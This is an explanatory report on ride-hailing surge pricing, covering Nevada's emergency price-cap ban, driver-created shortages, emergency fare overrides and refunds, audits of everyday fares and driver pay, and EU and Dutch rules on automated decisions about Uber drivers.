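The ban was one of several causes of the driver shortage. The number of active drivers in Nevada fell from more than 36,000 in March 2020 to fewer than 14,000 a year later, but casinos had closed and tourism had almost vanished, so most drivers had few passengers. Newton also mentioned unemployment benefits and fear of infection. Taxi companies, which the ban did not cover, struggled to find drivers too.

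Riders also faced shortages in places without Nevada's ban. WHYY's *Lyft and Uber prices are high* describes a rider who saw half-hour waits on both apps despite high fares, and reports that driver bonuses were not solving the problem. Uber had 22% fewer drivers in the first quarter of 2021 than a year earlier, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *High Prices, Long Wait Times*. Nevada's fall of more than 60% was much steeper, but few places depend so heavily on tourists.

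Governor Steve Sisolak ended the ban just before the Memorial Day weekend at the end of May. In mid-June, Lyft's *Rideshare rebound* (2021) reported that waits had fallen by as much as 35% in a month in markets such as Las Vegas. Over the same month, they fell by 25% to 30% in Austin, Houston, Nashville and several other cities outside Nevada. Much of the improvement in Las Vegas would probably have happened even if the ban had stayed in place.

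The best independent estimate comes from *Price Caps on Platforms using Dynamic Pricing* (Bibler and Tremblay, 2026). Bibler and Tremblay are economists at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and southern Nevada's regional transport commission funded their research. They used receipts from riders across the United States to compare the change in Nevada after the ban with changes elsewhere, and found that ending the ban raised prices by 11% to 17% and the number of trips by 13% to 16%. In a discussion of the paper, Carballa-Smichowski (2026) praised how they separated the effect of the ban from that of Covid restrictions.

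Prices and trips both rose when Nevada ended its cap, which suggests that the cap had been keeping drivers away. If a company with little competition is keeping fares high and serving fewer people, a well-chosen cap can lower fares and increase trips. Bibler and Tremblay estimate that ending Nevada's cap produced a gain of up to $145,000 to $180,000 a day for riders, drivers and companies combined.

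This result supports Uber's argument but suggests a smaller effect than Uber does. If drivers completed 50 of every 100 requests under the ban, an increase of 13% to 16% would bring that to 57 or 58. Higher fares would also have discouraged some requests, so the shortage would have shrunk further. Still, the ban alone cannot explain most of the missing rides.

The study also gives a rough idea of the effect of a smaller fare cut. Near the prices it covers, a 10% cut would lead riders to want at least 23% more trips and drivers to offer about 8% to 11% fewer. These are responses to a lasting change in ordinary prices, so they may be a poor guide to the first hour of an evacuation.

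### Shortages that drivers create

Fares can surge without an emergency or a large crowd. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) examines reports that drivers at Washington's Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together. With fewer cars online, the software raised the fare, and the drivers then came back online to collect it.

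The researchers explain the incentive with a game between two drivers, who share between one and two customers on average. If both stay online, they split the demand at the normal fare. If one goes offline, the fare rises, but the driver who stayed online is sure of a customer, while the one who left gets a customer only if there is a second. If both go offline, the fare reaches its maximum, and they return to split the demand.

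The table applies their formula to a $20 normal fare and an average of 1.8 customers. As in their model, drivers keep the whole fare. The second row cuts the maximum surcharge from $20 to $10, equivalent to a cap of 1.5 times the normal fare.

| Maximum surcharge | Both stay online | Offline while the other stays online | Online while the other is offline | Both go offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
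| $20 | $18.00 | $23.11 | $28.89 | $36.00 |
| $10 | $18.00 | $19.56 | $24.44 | $27.00 |

In both rows, a driver earns more by going offline, whatever the other driver does. The cap makes going offline less profitable but does not stop it.

A cap on the surcharge can even encourage drivers to go offline together when riders are very sensitive to price. If every extra dollar drives away 3% of customers, a $20 surcharge drives away 60% of them, and two drivers who go offline together earn an average of $14.40 each, less than the $18 they would earn by staying online. If the surcharge is capped at $10, only 30% of customers leave, and going offline earns the drivers an average of $18.90 each. Schröder and colleagues therefore doubt that limiting the surcharge is an effective response and warn that it may backfire. They favour more shared rides and better public transport, which make it riskier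 for drivers to hold out for a higher fare.

To see how common the pattern might be, the researchers recorded about 28 million price estimates on 137 Uber routes in 59 urban areas during 2019. At Reagan airport, evening fares spiked repeatedly with no matching change in the number of seats on arriving planes. They found similar spikes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. They acknowledge that they cannot prove from prices alone that drivers caused the spikes. Uber would need to check its own records of drivers going offline and returning.

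A shortage that drivers create to trigger a surcharge is a fault in the market, and staff should handle it differently from an attack or a flood. If records show many drivers at one airport going offline and returning within minutes, the company can stop counting those absences as a shortage. Switching off surge pricing also removes the surcharge the drivers are trying to create, but riders lose its benefits if the shortage turns out to be real.

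### Paying drivers more than riders are charged

During a surge, a company can cap fares and still keep driver pay high if it covers the difference, because it can set the two amounts separately. Garg and Nazerzadeh distinguish between the rider's price, which reduces demand, and the driver's pay, which encourages people to work at particular times and places.

For the $20 trip with a cap of 1.5, the rider pays $30. Without the cap, a multiplier of 3.0 would produce a $60 fare, and after a 25% fee the driver would receive $45. To pay that amount, the company gives up its fee and adds $15:

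company's addition = normal fare × [driver's multiplier × (1 − fee) − cap]

= $20 × [3.0 × 0.75 − 1.5] = $15

At 600 trips an hour, the additions cost $9,000 an hour, or $36,000 over four hours. The company also loses the $15 fee it would have earned on each trip without the cap, so its total loss compared with normal surge pricing is $18,000 an hour. A company with a small emergency budget could start by giving up its fee and adding nothing. It could then pay drivers as if the multiplier were 2.0, since $40 less the 25% fee is $30.

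The driver's multiplier should not keep following the surge calculation during the emergency, because drivers could still raise their pay by going offline, and the company would pay for the shortage they created. Staff can avoid this by setting a fixed supplement when the override begins. A flat $22.50 on top of the driver's usual share of the capped fare gives the same $45 on the $20 trip. On a $10 trip, the driver would receive $33.75 instead of the $22.50 that a multiplier of 3.0 would provide. A flat amount costs the company more on short trips, but those trips are especially useful in an evacuation because each car can return for more people.

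Extra pay for drivers solves only part of the problem, because low fares keep demand high and new drivers take time to arrive. It is more useful during a rail failure that lasts all evening than in the first ten minutes after a shooting.

Regulators could limit the company's share instead of the rider's fare. Bibler and Tremblay estimate that a 15% limit on commission would have produced 31% more total benefit in Nevada than the price cap did. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, prefers a limit in dollars, because a company restricted to a percentage can still earn more by raising fares. (This Hall is an economist at the University of Alabama, not the co-author of the Uber study.) With a limit of $5 a trip, Uber would earn the same from a $60 fare as from a $20 one, so ending the surge would not directly reduce its profit. The rider could still pay $60, so in an emergency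 regulators would also need a fare cap.

### When to suspend the service

The company should stop taking bookings when travelling is more dangerous than staying put, as it may be when roads are flooded, an attacker is still at large or police have ordered people to stay indoors. Lu and colleagues found that the surge map attracts drivers, so a high surge price would draw them towards the danger even if no rider paid it. Extra pay would draw them more strongly. The company should remove the affected area from the map as soon as it learns of the danger.

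Suspension strands anyone who has no other way to leave. A wildfire may make some roads deadly while people need others to escape, so staff should follow official evacuation routes and suspend service only on the dangerous roads. They can stop new pick-ups inside a police cordon, direct riders to a safe meeting point outside it and help drivers already carrying passengers find a way out. In Nevada, a company must notify the transport authority before it interrupts service for more than 48 hours in any 180-day period, so an emergency plan there should include that notice.

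### Matching the override to the place and the time

The following choices are recommendations, and a company should test them against its own records.

| Situation | Override | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion or shooting, with people leaving on foot | Switch-off, with a flat supplement for drivers | The scene and the streets people are walking to |
| Rail failure at rush hour | Cap of 1.5 to 2.0, with a supplement if waits grow | Districts that the stopped lines serve |
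| Ordered evacuation | Free rides to safety, with a supplement for drivers | Pick-ups inside the evacuation zone |
| Roads closed or an order to stay indoors | Suspension | The closed area only |
| Emergency lasting weeks | Moderate cap, reviewed regularly | Places where the emergency still affects travel |

Free rides need the tightest limits. If anyone in the city can claim one, people on ordinary journeys will compete for cars with people fleeing danger. Limiting the offer to trips that start in the danger zone and end at a shelter, a hospital or a working station keeps more cars available for people fleeing.

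Staff could combine overrides by suspending pick-ups inside the cordon, switching off surge pricing for a mile around it and applying a cap beyond that. Without the outer cap, people who walked just past that mile would face the full surge price, and drivers would have a reason to wait for them there instead of going closer. But a wide boundary is expensive. Doubling the radius from one mile to two quadruples the area, so if bookings are evenly spread, 600 trips an hour become 2,400, and a $15 addition per trip costs $36,000 an hour.

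Nevada's rule leaves less room for such choices. In August 2026, during wildfires in part of Washoe County, the Nevada Transportation Authority reminded companies in *Rideshare Surge Pricing Prohibited During Governor's Declared State of Emergency* (2026) to charge no more than the base fare throughout the county until the emergency ended. This limit is easy to enforce and to explain to riders, but it also applies in neighbourhoods the fire has not reached.

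The length of an override matters as much as its area. While the Covid ban was still in force, Nevada's regulators considered allowing surge pricing to resume seven days after an emergency declaration. When the governor lifted the ban, the Associated Press reported that future bans would last 30 days. The rule in the state's code in April 2026 contained neither limit. In 2021, Uber proposed allowing surge pricing during emergencies up to the average of the three highest multipliers of the previous 60 days, according to The Nevada Independent's *Surge pricing in emergencies, monitored self-driving cars among bills affecting ride-hailing companies*. The state had already banned surge pricing for a year by the spring of 2021, so an average counted back from then would have been 1.0, which means no surge. For the proposal to allow any surge pricing in such a long emergency, the 60 days would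 have had to end when the emergency began.

Staff can avoid a long, unplanned switch-off by deciding at the start when they will review it. During the first hours, they can leave fares at the normal level and watch how many requests drivers complete. If waits keep growing after the immediate danger has passed, the next step is to raise drivers' pay or replace the switch-off with a cap of 1.5.

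## Ending the override, refunding riders and reviewing the response

Drivers stay away if a fare cap lasts too long, but stranded riders face surge pricing if it ends too soon. Uber's emergency policy covers when staff may cap fares but has no rule for removing the cap.

### When normal pricing should return

Ending the override after a fixed period is the simplest rule. Software can apply it without supervision, and drivers know when fares can rise again. But nobody knows at the start how long an emergency will last. When the overhead wire broke near Homebush in May 2025, a two-hour cap that began when the railway declared a critical incident would have expired at 5:02 p.m. According to Schott and colleagues, passengers were still climbing down from the stranded train at that time, and the last got off at 5:57.

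An official all-clear can also come too early. After Sydney's rail failure in March 2023, the all-clear came just after 4 p.m., about 15 minutes after Uber capped fares. The New Daily reported that the disruption lasted into the next morning's peak. A company that lifted its cap at the all-clear would have restored surge pricing as the evening rush began.

During the Homebush incident in May 2025, the railway lowered its classification from a crisis to a critical incident at 11:07 p.m., when some executives expected trains to run normally the next day. Work on the wire did not begin until 3:30 a.m., and normal service returned only on the morning of 22 May. Schott and colleagues recommended keeping an incident at its highest level until service is back to normal.

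Some emergencies are never officially declared, so they have no official end. Schneider (2022) reported that New York City did not declare a state of emergency on the day of the Brooklyn subway shooting.

Under the New South Wales agreement, Uber limits surge pricing until alternative public transport is in place and demand has fallen. This suits a rail failure better because the limit depends on whether people can get home. But neither condition has a numerical threshold, and officials have worded the second in two ways. According to the NSW Government's announcement, the limit lasts until demand "reduces", but a transport spokeswoman told Packer that it lasts until demand "is met". If requests fell from 1,000 an hour to 700 but drivers could complete only 500, Uber could end the limit under the first wording but not under the second.

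The condition about alternative transport also needs a measure of capacity. Schott and colleagues considered the railway's 17 replacement buses "nowhere near enough", but those buses would have satisfied a rule that only required replacement buses to be running.

The cap also complicates the test for demand because lower fares encourage requests, which may stay high after the stranded passengers have gone home. The number of people opening the app is a better measure, since they open it before they see a price.

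A company could combine the three approaches. It would keep the cap for a minimum period, such as the two hours after an all-clear in Kyiv's memorandum. A named person would then end the cap once app openings and completed requests were both near their usual levels for that hour and the transport operator had confirmed that it had enough capacity. Otherwise that person would extend the cap and set a time for the next review. Uber did something similar during the January 2025 rail strike, when it extended Wednesday's cap to Thursday.

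### Avoiding a sudden jump in fares

When staff remove a cap, the software can immediately charge the multiplier it kept calculating while the cap was in place. The New South Wales cap is twice the normal fare, while uncapped fares can reach four or five times normal, according to The Daily Aus' *Uber will limit surge pricing in NSW*. A trip that normally costs $20 would cost at most $40 under the cap. If the underlying multiplier were still 4.0 when the cap ended, the next rider would pay $80 for the same trip.

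Staff can avoid this by raising the cap in steps. If they add 0.5 every 15 minutes, the trip's maximum fare rises from $40 to $50, $60, $70 and then $80 over an hour. The higher fares discourage some requests and may attract drivers, so the underlying multiplier may fall before the cap reaches it. If the multiplier has fallen to 2.6 when the cap reaches 3.0, the rider pays $52, and if it keeps falling, nobody pays $80.

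During a gradual return, drivers who know that the cap will rise at 6 p.m. have a reason to stay offline until then, so the company should keep the steps small and not announce their times. Ride-hailing companies do not appear to have published any test of a gradual return, and the steps above are only examples.

### What riders got back

Uber's refunds after four emergencies followed four different rules.

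| Emergency | Refund promised | Who had to act | Driver pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney siege, 2014 | All surge charges | Uber asked riders to email | Reportedly kept at surge rates |
| London Bridge attack, 2017 | Whole fares around the affected area | Not stated | Not stated |
| Brooklyn shooting, 2022 | "Unintended charges" | Not stated, though riders could report problems in the app | Not stated |
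| Sydney rail failure, 2023 | Anything above the cap | Nobody; refunds were automatic | Not stated |

In 2014, Uber asked riders who had already paid for trips out of central Sydney to email its support address, according to SiliconANGLE's *Uber unfairly attacked over surge pricing during Sydney terror attack* (2014). CNNMoney (2014) reported that Uber would refund up to A$200. In a later apology posted by Curran, Uber instead described all the higher fares as "fully refunded". It also said that no rider had paid to leave the district that day, which implies that it refunded whole fares and not just the surge. A rider who paid A$100 at four times the normal price would get back A$75 if Uber refunded only the surge, and A$100 if it refunded the whole fare.

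Uber then offered free rides, limited to one per person, according to Netimperative. KQED reported that the company still seemed to be charging higher rates in other parts of Sydney. "Uber is paying for these rides," the company said in a statement quoted in TNW's *Uber offers free rides out of Sydney CBD following hostage situation* (2014). It reportedly promised to pay the drivers as if surge pricing were still in effect.

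After the London Bridge attack, Uber promised to refund all fares in the affected areas, John reported. Elvidge (2017), in *London Bridge Attack*, described rides "from around the affected area" as free but did not say where that area ended. Uber had suspended surge pricing across all of central London, so a rider there could have been charged a normal fare without qualifying for a free ride.

The refund promise after Brooklyn was the vaguest. Uber offered to refund anyone who had "experienced unintended charges", according to Davalos. But the software had raised fares as Uber designed it to, so riders could not tell which charges counted as unintended. Uber's current emergency policy still uses the phrase. Lyft promised to adjust fares for "certain riders" and later told Schneider's newspaper that it had helped thousands.

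Uber's 2023 procedure was the best of the four. Uber promised to refund automatically, within 48 hours, anything riders had paid above the cap during the outage. However, it did not state the cap, so riders could not check the amount. On the reported A$216 trip that usually cost A$20, a cap of twice the usual fare would mean a refund of A$176, and a cap of three times the usual fare would mean a refund of A$156.

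Automatic refunds reach riders who do not know they overpaid or are too shaken to complain. If riders must claim a $24 refund themselves and only 400 of 1,000 do, the company pays $9,600 instead of $24,000. A ride-hailing company already has a payment record for every trip, whereas railway staff at Homebush took no names or contact details from the stranded passengers.

Refunds should also be in money. The transport agency offered free travel days after the Homebush failure, but these did not help Jane Everage, the passenger Schott and colleagues interviewed, because her weekly travel already exceeded the A$50 limit beyond which trips were free.

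### Calculating a refund

The refund depends on the multiplier the rider paid and the one the company decides it should have charged:

refund = normal fare × (multiplier charged − multiplier allowed)

A rider charged a multiplier of 4.0 on a $20 trip paid $80. Capping the multiplier at 2.8 gives a refund of $20 × (4.0 − 2.8) = $24, and removing all surge gives $20 × (4.0 − 1.0) = $60. The table also includes a refund of the whole fare, as in London. Its last column assumes that the company takes 25% of the fare and recalculates the driver's pay from the reduced fare.

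| Refund rule | Rider finally pays | Refund per trip | Refund for 1,000 trips | Driver would lose per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down to a cap of 2.8 | $56 | $24 | $24,000 | $18 |
| All surge removed | $20 | $60 | $60,000 | $45 |
| Whole fare | $0 | $80 | $80,000 | $60 |

The company should bear this cost, because the driver accepted the trip at the pay offered and had no control over the delay. On the $80 trip, the driver earned $60 and the company $20. To refund $24 without cutting the driver's pay, the company gives up its $20 and adds $4. For a $60 refund, it adds $40, or $40,000 over 1,000 such trips. A written rule on who pays is especially useful because Uber's *Refund Policy* (2026), a page for customers in Mauritius, describes the company as an intermediary between riders and independent providers, which could leave the question in doubt.

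Refunds should bring earlier riders' fares down to the cap that staff set in the override. If the cap is 2.8 times the normal fare, a rider who paid more than that for a trip that normally costs $20 should get back everything above $56. Refunding the whole surge would leave that rider paying $20, while people who booked the same trip under the cap paid $56.

### Keeping an incident record

Staff need a record of the emergency to calculate refunds and to find out what delayed the response. They should start it when the first alert arrives, since people soon forget when they made each decision. They should also stop any automatic deletion of the relevant data.

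| Entry | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Times | Start of the event, first alert, confirmation, approval, first corrected price on a phone, end of the override |
| Prices shown | Every quote in the area, including those that riders declined, with the normal fare |
| Area | A map of the override and the time of each change |
| People who decided | Name, role and authority for each decision |
| Reasons | What staff knew at that moment and which options they rejected |
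| Messages | Alerts from officials and all messages to riders, drivers and the press |
| Trips affected | Fare, driver's pay and refund for each trip |

Such records could settle open disputes. A map and a log of prices could show whether surge pricing lasted past midnight after the London attack, as claimed in ITPro's report. In 2023, Uber told SBS that its software caps surge pricing and that some of the prices people had reported were "impossible". A record of accepted trips would not resolve that dispute, because some riders may have seen a price and never booked.

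Outsiders can check part of the record in New York, where the city publishes trip data from large ride-hailing companies. The UCLA Labor Center has used the data to compare fares with driver pay. Researchers could also use it to look for unusual fares on the day of the Brooklyn shooting, but it doesn't show quotes that riders refused.

### Looking for failures in the process first

Before blaming an employee for being slow to override the automated pricing, reviewers should check whether that person received the alert, understood it and had permission to act. If any of these conditions was not met, a replacement will face the same problem.

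The Homebush investigation did this well. Inspectors had looked at the overhead wire six weeks before it broke and reported nothing wrong. Schott and colleagues found that the inspectors had used binoculars from too far away to see how thin the wire was. Staff should have measured the wire during a hands-on inspection in October 2024, but the job card abbreviated the instructions and they seem not to have known this was required. A 2020 scan had detected the thin wire, but nobody entered the result in the system that generates repair orders.

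Some people can still be at fault under this approach. Schott and colleagues criticised the incident's leaders for weak and undisciplined management but found no fault with the repair crew. In a pricing review, the reviewers should hold an employee accountable for ignoring a clear rule, but only after establishing that the employee could have followed it.

Reviewers should also divide the delay by cause. Sydney Trains attributes all the delay from an incident to the branch where it began, which can hide slow decisions elsewhere. In its 2023 statement, which 2GB published in full, Uber similarly emphasised Transport for NSW's late warning and did not mention any delay of its own.

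Each action from a review needs an owner, a deadline and a test. Transport for NSW's action plan committed the railway to sending app alerts swiftly after a major incident, with a deadline of November 2025. In May, the first app alert had gone out almost 18 hours after the train stopped. The plan gives most actions a date but rarely names a responsible person or explains how anyone will check that the change worked.

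Completing an action does not prove that it solved the problem. After a similar wire failure at Redfern in 2024, Sydney's railway briefed staff on when they could let passengers off a train, but the same confusion returned at Homebush. A ride-hailing company that gives shift leaders permission to cap fares should therefore close that action only after the capped fare reaches test phones on time in an unannounced night drill run by someone outside the team. It should repeat the drill six months later because improvements can fade. A repair programme helped cut temporary speed limits on Sydney's railway to nine by August 2024, but there were a record 65 the following February.

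### What to tell the public

Uber was unusually direct in its 2014 apology. It called the delay in stopping surge pricing "the wrong decision", acknowledging that people, not only software, were responsible.

The rest of the apology is weaker. Uber attributed the anger partly to poor communication and called it "unfortunate" that people had the "perception" that Uber acted against the public interest, but riders had not misunderstood the fares. Mumbrella's *Uber apologises over Sydney Siege price surge* notes that the apology also did not address Uber's own social media posts promoting the higher rates. The apology gave no times, number of riders or refund total, and no deadline for the promised global policy.

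Later statements admitted less. In 2017 and 2023, Uber stressed that it had acted as soon as it knew. After the Brooklyn shooting, City A.M.'s *Uber and Lyft U-turn following New York shooting surge charge* reported that Uber and Lyft had apologised. The newspaper asked Uber whether human error or an automated system had caused the surge charge, but the article does not give an answer.

A better explanation, with illustrative figures, would be: "Surge pricing continued for 62 minutes after the trains stopped. Our system recorded the high fares but did not alert anyone who could cap them. We have refunded $24,000 to 1,000 riders, and the drivers have kept their full pay. We will add an alert by 1 June, test it and publish the results."

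None of the companies appears to have published a full review of any of these emergencies. They may fear lawsuits or want to protect security procedures, and they have to make a first statement before they know all the facts, but they could still publish a report later. The Homebush review set out the railway's mistakes in detail and changed the passenger's name to protect her privacy. A ride-hailing company could publish its timeline, the number of trips affected and its progress on each correction without naming employees or revealing security contacts.

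## Overseeing everyday prices and driver pay

A security centre watches for sudden events, such as an explosion or a stopped railway, and a pricing rule that wrongly adds 2% to some fares every day does not cause one. The error adds 40 cents to a $20 trip, which few riders would notice, but across a million affected trips a week the overcharge totals $400,000. By comparison, the slowest emergency procedure in the earlier example let 400 riders pay $10 more than the cap allowed, a total of $4,000.

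Monitoring after a model's release can miss the same rule, because it compares the new version with the old one and both may contain it. To find the rule, a company has to compare trips that should have cost the same, look for patterns in complaints, and audit fares and pay on a fixed schedule. Uber and Lyft treat the details of their pricing as confidential, so the best evidence on everyday prices comes from outsiders.

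### Different prices for the same ride

In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports recruited 174 volunteers to check whether Uber and Lyft charge different customers different prices for the same ride. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* describes two kinds of test. In the first, volunteers opened the apps and recorded prices for 30 set routes in 17 states, 15 on each app. They generally checked each price within six minutes of one another, and often within the same minute. In the second, volunteers in Portland, Oregon, bought rides from drivers who had agreed to take part, so the researchers could compare the riders' and drivers' receipts.

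On all 30 routes, the quotes fell into at least two groups that were 5% or more apart. The median gap between the lowest and highest groups was 42.4%, enough to raise a $20 fare to about $28.50. On an 18-mile Lyft trip across Kansas City, about half of the 55 volunteers saw a price near $40, seven saw less than $31, and the highest price was around $65.

Two of the tests show how much discounts contributed, since every volunteer in each recorded the price in the same minute.

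| Test | Volunteers | Price before discounts | Price after discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Phoenix area, 5:47 p.m. | 18 | About $55 to $60 | $41.21 to $56.96 |
| Lyft, Atlanta, 8:26 p.m. | 37 | $12.92 to $14.99 | $2.28 to $14.99 |

In Phoenix, the highest price was about 9% above the lowest before discounts and 38% above it afterwards. In Atlanta, the highest price was 16% above the lowest before discounts and more than six times the lowest afterwards.

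Nearly half of the quotes showed a discount, and Consumer Reports judged 12.4% of those discounts to be fake. One rider's app crossed out $82.08 and offered $65.95, while another rider saw $65.95 with no discount and 40 more saw prices within a few cents of it. On a short Miami route, 19 of the 24 riders with a supposed discount would have paid about the same as a rider without one. Uber replied that a crossed-out price beside the words "Fares lower than usual" is a comparison with past fares and does not promise a discount, but a rider who believes she has saved $16 still has no reason to complain.

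Consumer Reports (2026) corrected these figures after its first announcement. Uber had matched the anonymised test data to its own records and found three mistakes by volunteers, one of whom had priced rides on Uber Reserve, a more expensive service. Removing the faulty quotes cut the median gap from 49.8% to 42.4% and raised the share of fake discounts from 10.8% to 12.4%. A few errors can change the gap substantially because it depends on the highest and lowest quotes. The correction also showed that Uber can trace individual quotes well enough to run a much better version of this test itself.

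Both companies rejected the findings. Lyft argued that dozens of people checking one route at once could have raised demand and changed the price. Christo Wilson, a co-author of the 2015 study of Uber's surge prices, doubted that a few dozen people could have that effect outside a very busy area. Uber said that its prices change "nearly every second", and that small errors in a phone's location or a delay in loading the app can alter a quote. On many routes, however, several volunteers saw exactly the same price, which would be unlikely if every quote moved independently.

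The test could not control for driver supply, expected pick-up times, traffic or the exact position of each phone. Consumer Reports considered these limits too small to affect its findings. That is reasonable for the finding that people saw different prices, but the missing information matters a great deal for explaining why the prices differed.

### Whether personal data explains the gap

Uber and Lyft both deny using personal data to set base fares but acknowledge using it to choose who receives a discount. Consumer Reports does not dispute the denial, but it questions whether market conditions alone can explain the price differences. That is a weaker claim than many readers will have taken from its headline about using AI "to Get More Money Out of You".

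Other explanations fit some of the results. Companies routinely test prices by assigning riders to groups at random, which would produce different fares without using personal data. The two clusters of Atlanta base fares, at about $12.93 and $14.99, could come from an experiment with two price levels, or from two estimates of the route or of the supply of drivers.

The companies' patents are suggestive but not conclusive. Lyft's patents describe a score for a customer's willingness to pay, and Uber's describe models that use a person's typing speed and the angle at which they hold their phone. A patent shows that a company wanted to protect an idea, but the company may never have used it.

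In a better test, researchers would put two phones side by side, request the same trip on both at the same moment, then swap the accounts and repeat. If the higher price follows the account over many rounds, something about the account is affecting it. To learn what, they would need many accounts that differ in one known respect, such as how often the owner rejects a quote. A company can more simply rerun stored requests through its pricing model with the personal information removed. If the fares change, the model was using that information.

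Prices could still be unfair in some respects if companies stopped using personal data to set them. Consumer Reports cites a study of Chicago that found higher Uber and Lyft fares on trips linked to lower-income and nonwhite neighbourhoods. Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" because it used neighbourhood demographics. But a model that uses only the pick-up point and destination can still produce higher fares for some communities, so an audit has to examine the fares as well as the model's inputs.

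### Driver pay in the United Kingdom

Drivers face a similar difficulty because each sees only the pay for their own trips. Binns and colleagues obtained records from many drivers by using data protection law, which entitles people in Britain to a copy of the information a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit group that represents gig workers, requested trip records from 2016 to 2024 for the study's 258 drivers. The researchers compared inflation-adjusted hourly pay in the year before and the year after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in February 2023.

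| Time counted as work | Average hourly pay before | Average hourly pay after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only driving to pick-ups and carrying riders | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

British courts have accepted the first definition of working time, while Uber pays drivers according to the second. Dividing one row by the other gives the approximate share of logged-in time that drivers spent on jobs, which fell from 60% to 53%. Most of the drop in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits between trips, which an audit of pay per trip would have missed.

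The study also followed 114 drivers who worked in both years. In the later year, 93 of them earned less per hour and 21 earned more, and the group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Because the drivers were the same people, a change in who was driving cannot explain the fall. Binns and colleagues say this drop was larger than the whole sample's, but their inflation-adjusted figures show a larger drop for the whole sample, so the two comparisons probably treat inflation differently.

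Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, but the amount it kept for each hour a driver spent on jobs rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. This was possible because Uber took a larger percentage of expensive trips. If it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, for example, its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Some of the 38% rise may also be inflation, since the paper does not describe these amounts as adjusted for it.

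Pay also became harder to predict. The researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to estimate pay in the next, scoring it on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below zero is worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. A model trained on 2023, a year under the new system, scored 0.89 for 2024. The low score for 2023 fits drivers' complaints that their experience no longer helped them judge what a trip would pay. But a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 for 2023, so the −54 may be due as much to an unreliable model as to the new pricing.

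The sample is a small part of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and drivers who sign up with a campaigning group may be less satisfied than others. Rider demand and the number of drivers also changed during the period, which may explain part of the fall in hourly pay. The files did not contain usable fares for the year immediately before the change, which leaves a gap in the comparison of Uber's cut.

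Uber said it did "not recognise the figures" and called some of the claims "totally false", according to BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It pointed out that drivers see what a trip will pay before accepting it and receive a weekly breakdown. It also said its average weekly share had been stable for several years. The study found a stable average too, so this reply does not address the larger cuts Uber takes on expensive trips or the longer waits. Uber could answer the doubts about the sample by publishing the same measures for all its British drivers.

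### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union has written some of these checks into law in the Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831). The directive covers software that makes or supports decisions about people who work through an app, expressly including decisions about their earnings and the price of individual jobs. It does not give riders a right to challenge a fare.

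The main duties that bear on pay are:

- **Information.** The company must tell workers which kinds of decision the software makes, the main factors it uses and their relative importance.
- **Evaluation.** At least every two years, the company must assess how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. Workers' representatives take part and receive the results.
- **Oversight staff.** The company needs enough people with the competence, training and authority to override the software. It may not dismiss or punish them for doing so.
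- **Correction.** If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that broke workers' rights, the company must take the necessary steps, which can mean changing the system or switching it off.
- **Explanation and review.** A worker can ask for an explanation of an automated decision, discuss it with a named contact and request a review. The company must answer a review request within two weeks and put right a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation.

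The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account, but not to decide each price, which would be unworkable for a company that sets millions of prices a day. People therefore have to supervise the pricing rule and its results. The protection for staff who do this matters because overriding a profitable rule could cost their employer a great deal.

Two years is a long time between evaluations of software that changes every few weeks. If the directive had applied to Uber's British business, the company could have introduced dynamic pricing in February 2023 and completed its evaluation in early 2025. Drivers can get a review sooner, but a review is better suited to a mistake on one trip than to a pattern across many. A driver who questions the pay for a £12 job will get an answer about that job but will not learn what other drivers earned for similar ones. The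 evaluation should reveal such a pattern, provided the company gives workers' representatives enough detail to find it.

Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported that all but four governments missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting the directive into national law. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of Human Rights Watch, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, left Lithuania out of their count, published the day before the deadline, and found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law.

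An EU directive generally does not bind a private company until a country writes it into national law. In most of the EU, drivers who want to challenge automated decisions about their pay must still rely mainly on older law, especially the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### When human involvement is only symbolic

The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company can avoid that restriction by showing that an employee took part, so courts have to judge whether the employee made any real difference. European regulators advise checking whether the person had the authority and competence to change the decision and considered all the relevant information.

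The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test on 4 April 2023, in cases drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. The company argued that staff in Kraków, Poland, had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges found the staff's role little more than symbolic. The employees had decided from a distance, and the drivers had no chance to give their side.

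The court also ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' personal data in dynamic pricing and allocating work, and ordered Ola to explain the earnings profiles and fraud scores it kept on drivers. Neither company could refuse simply by calling the information a trade secret. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 because it had not fully complied in two drivers' cases.

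A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* explains that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically deactivated drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings. The Dutch authority found that this broke the ban on fully automated decisions and that Uber had not informed drivers properly. Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

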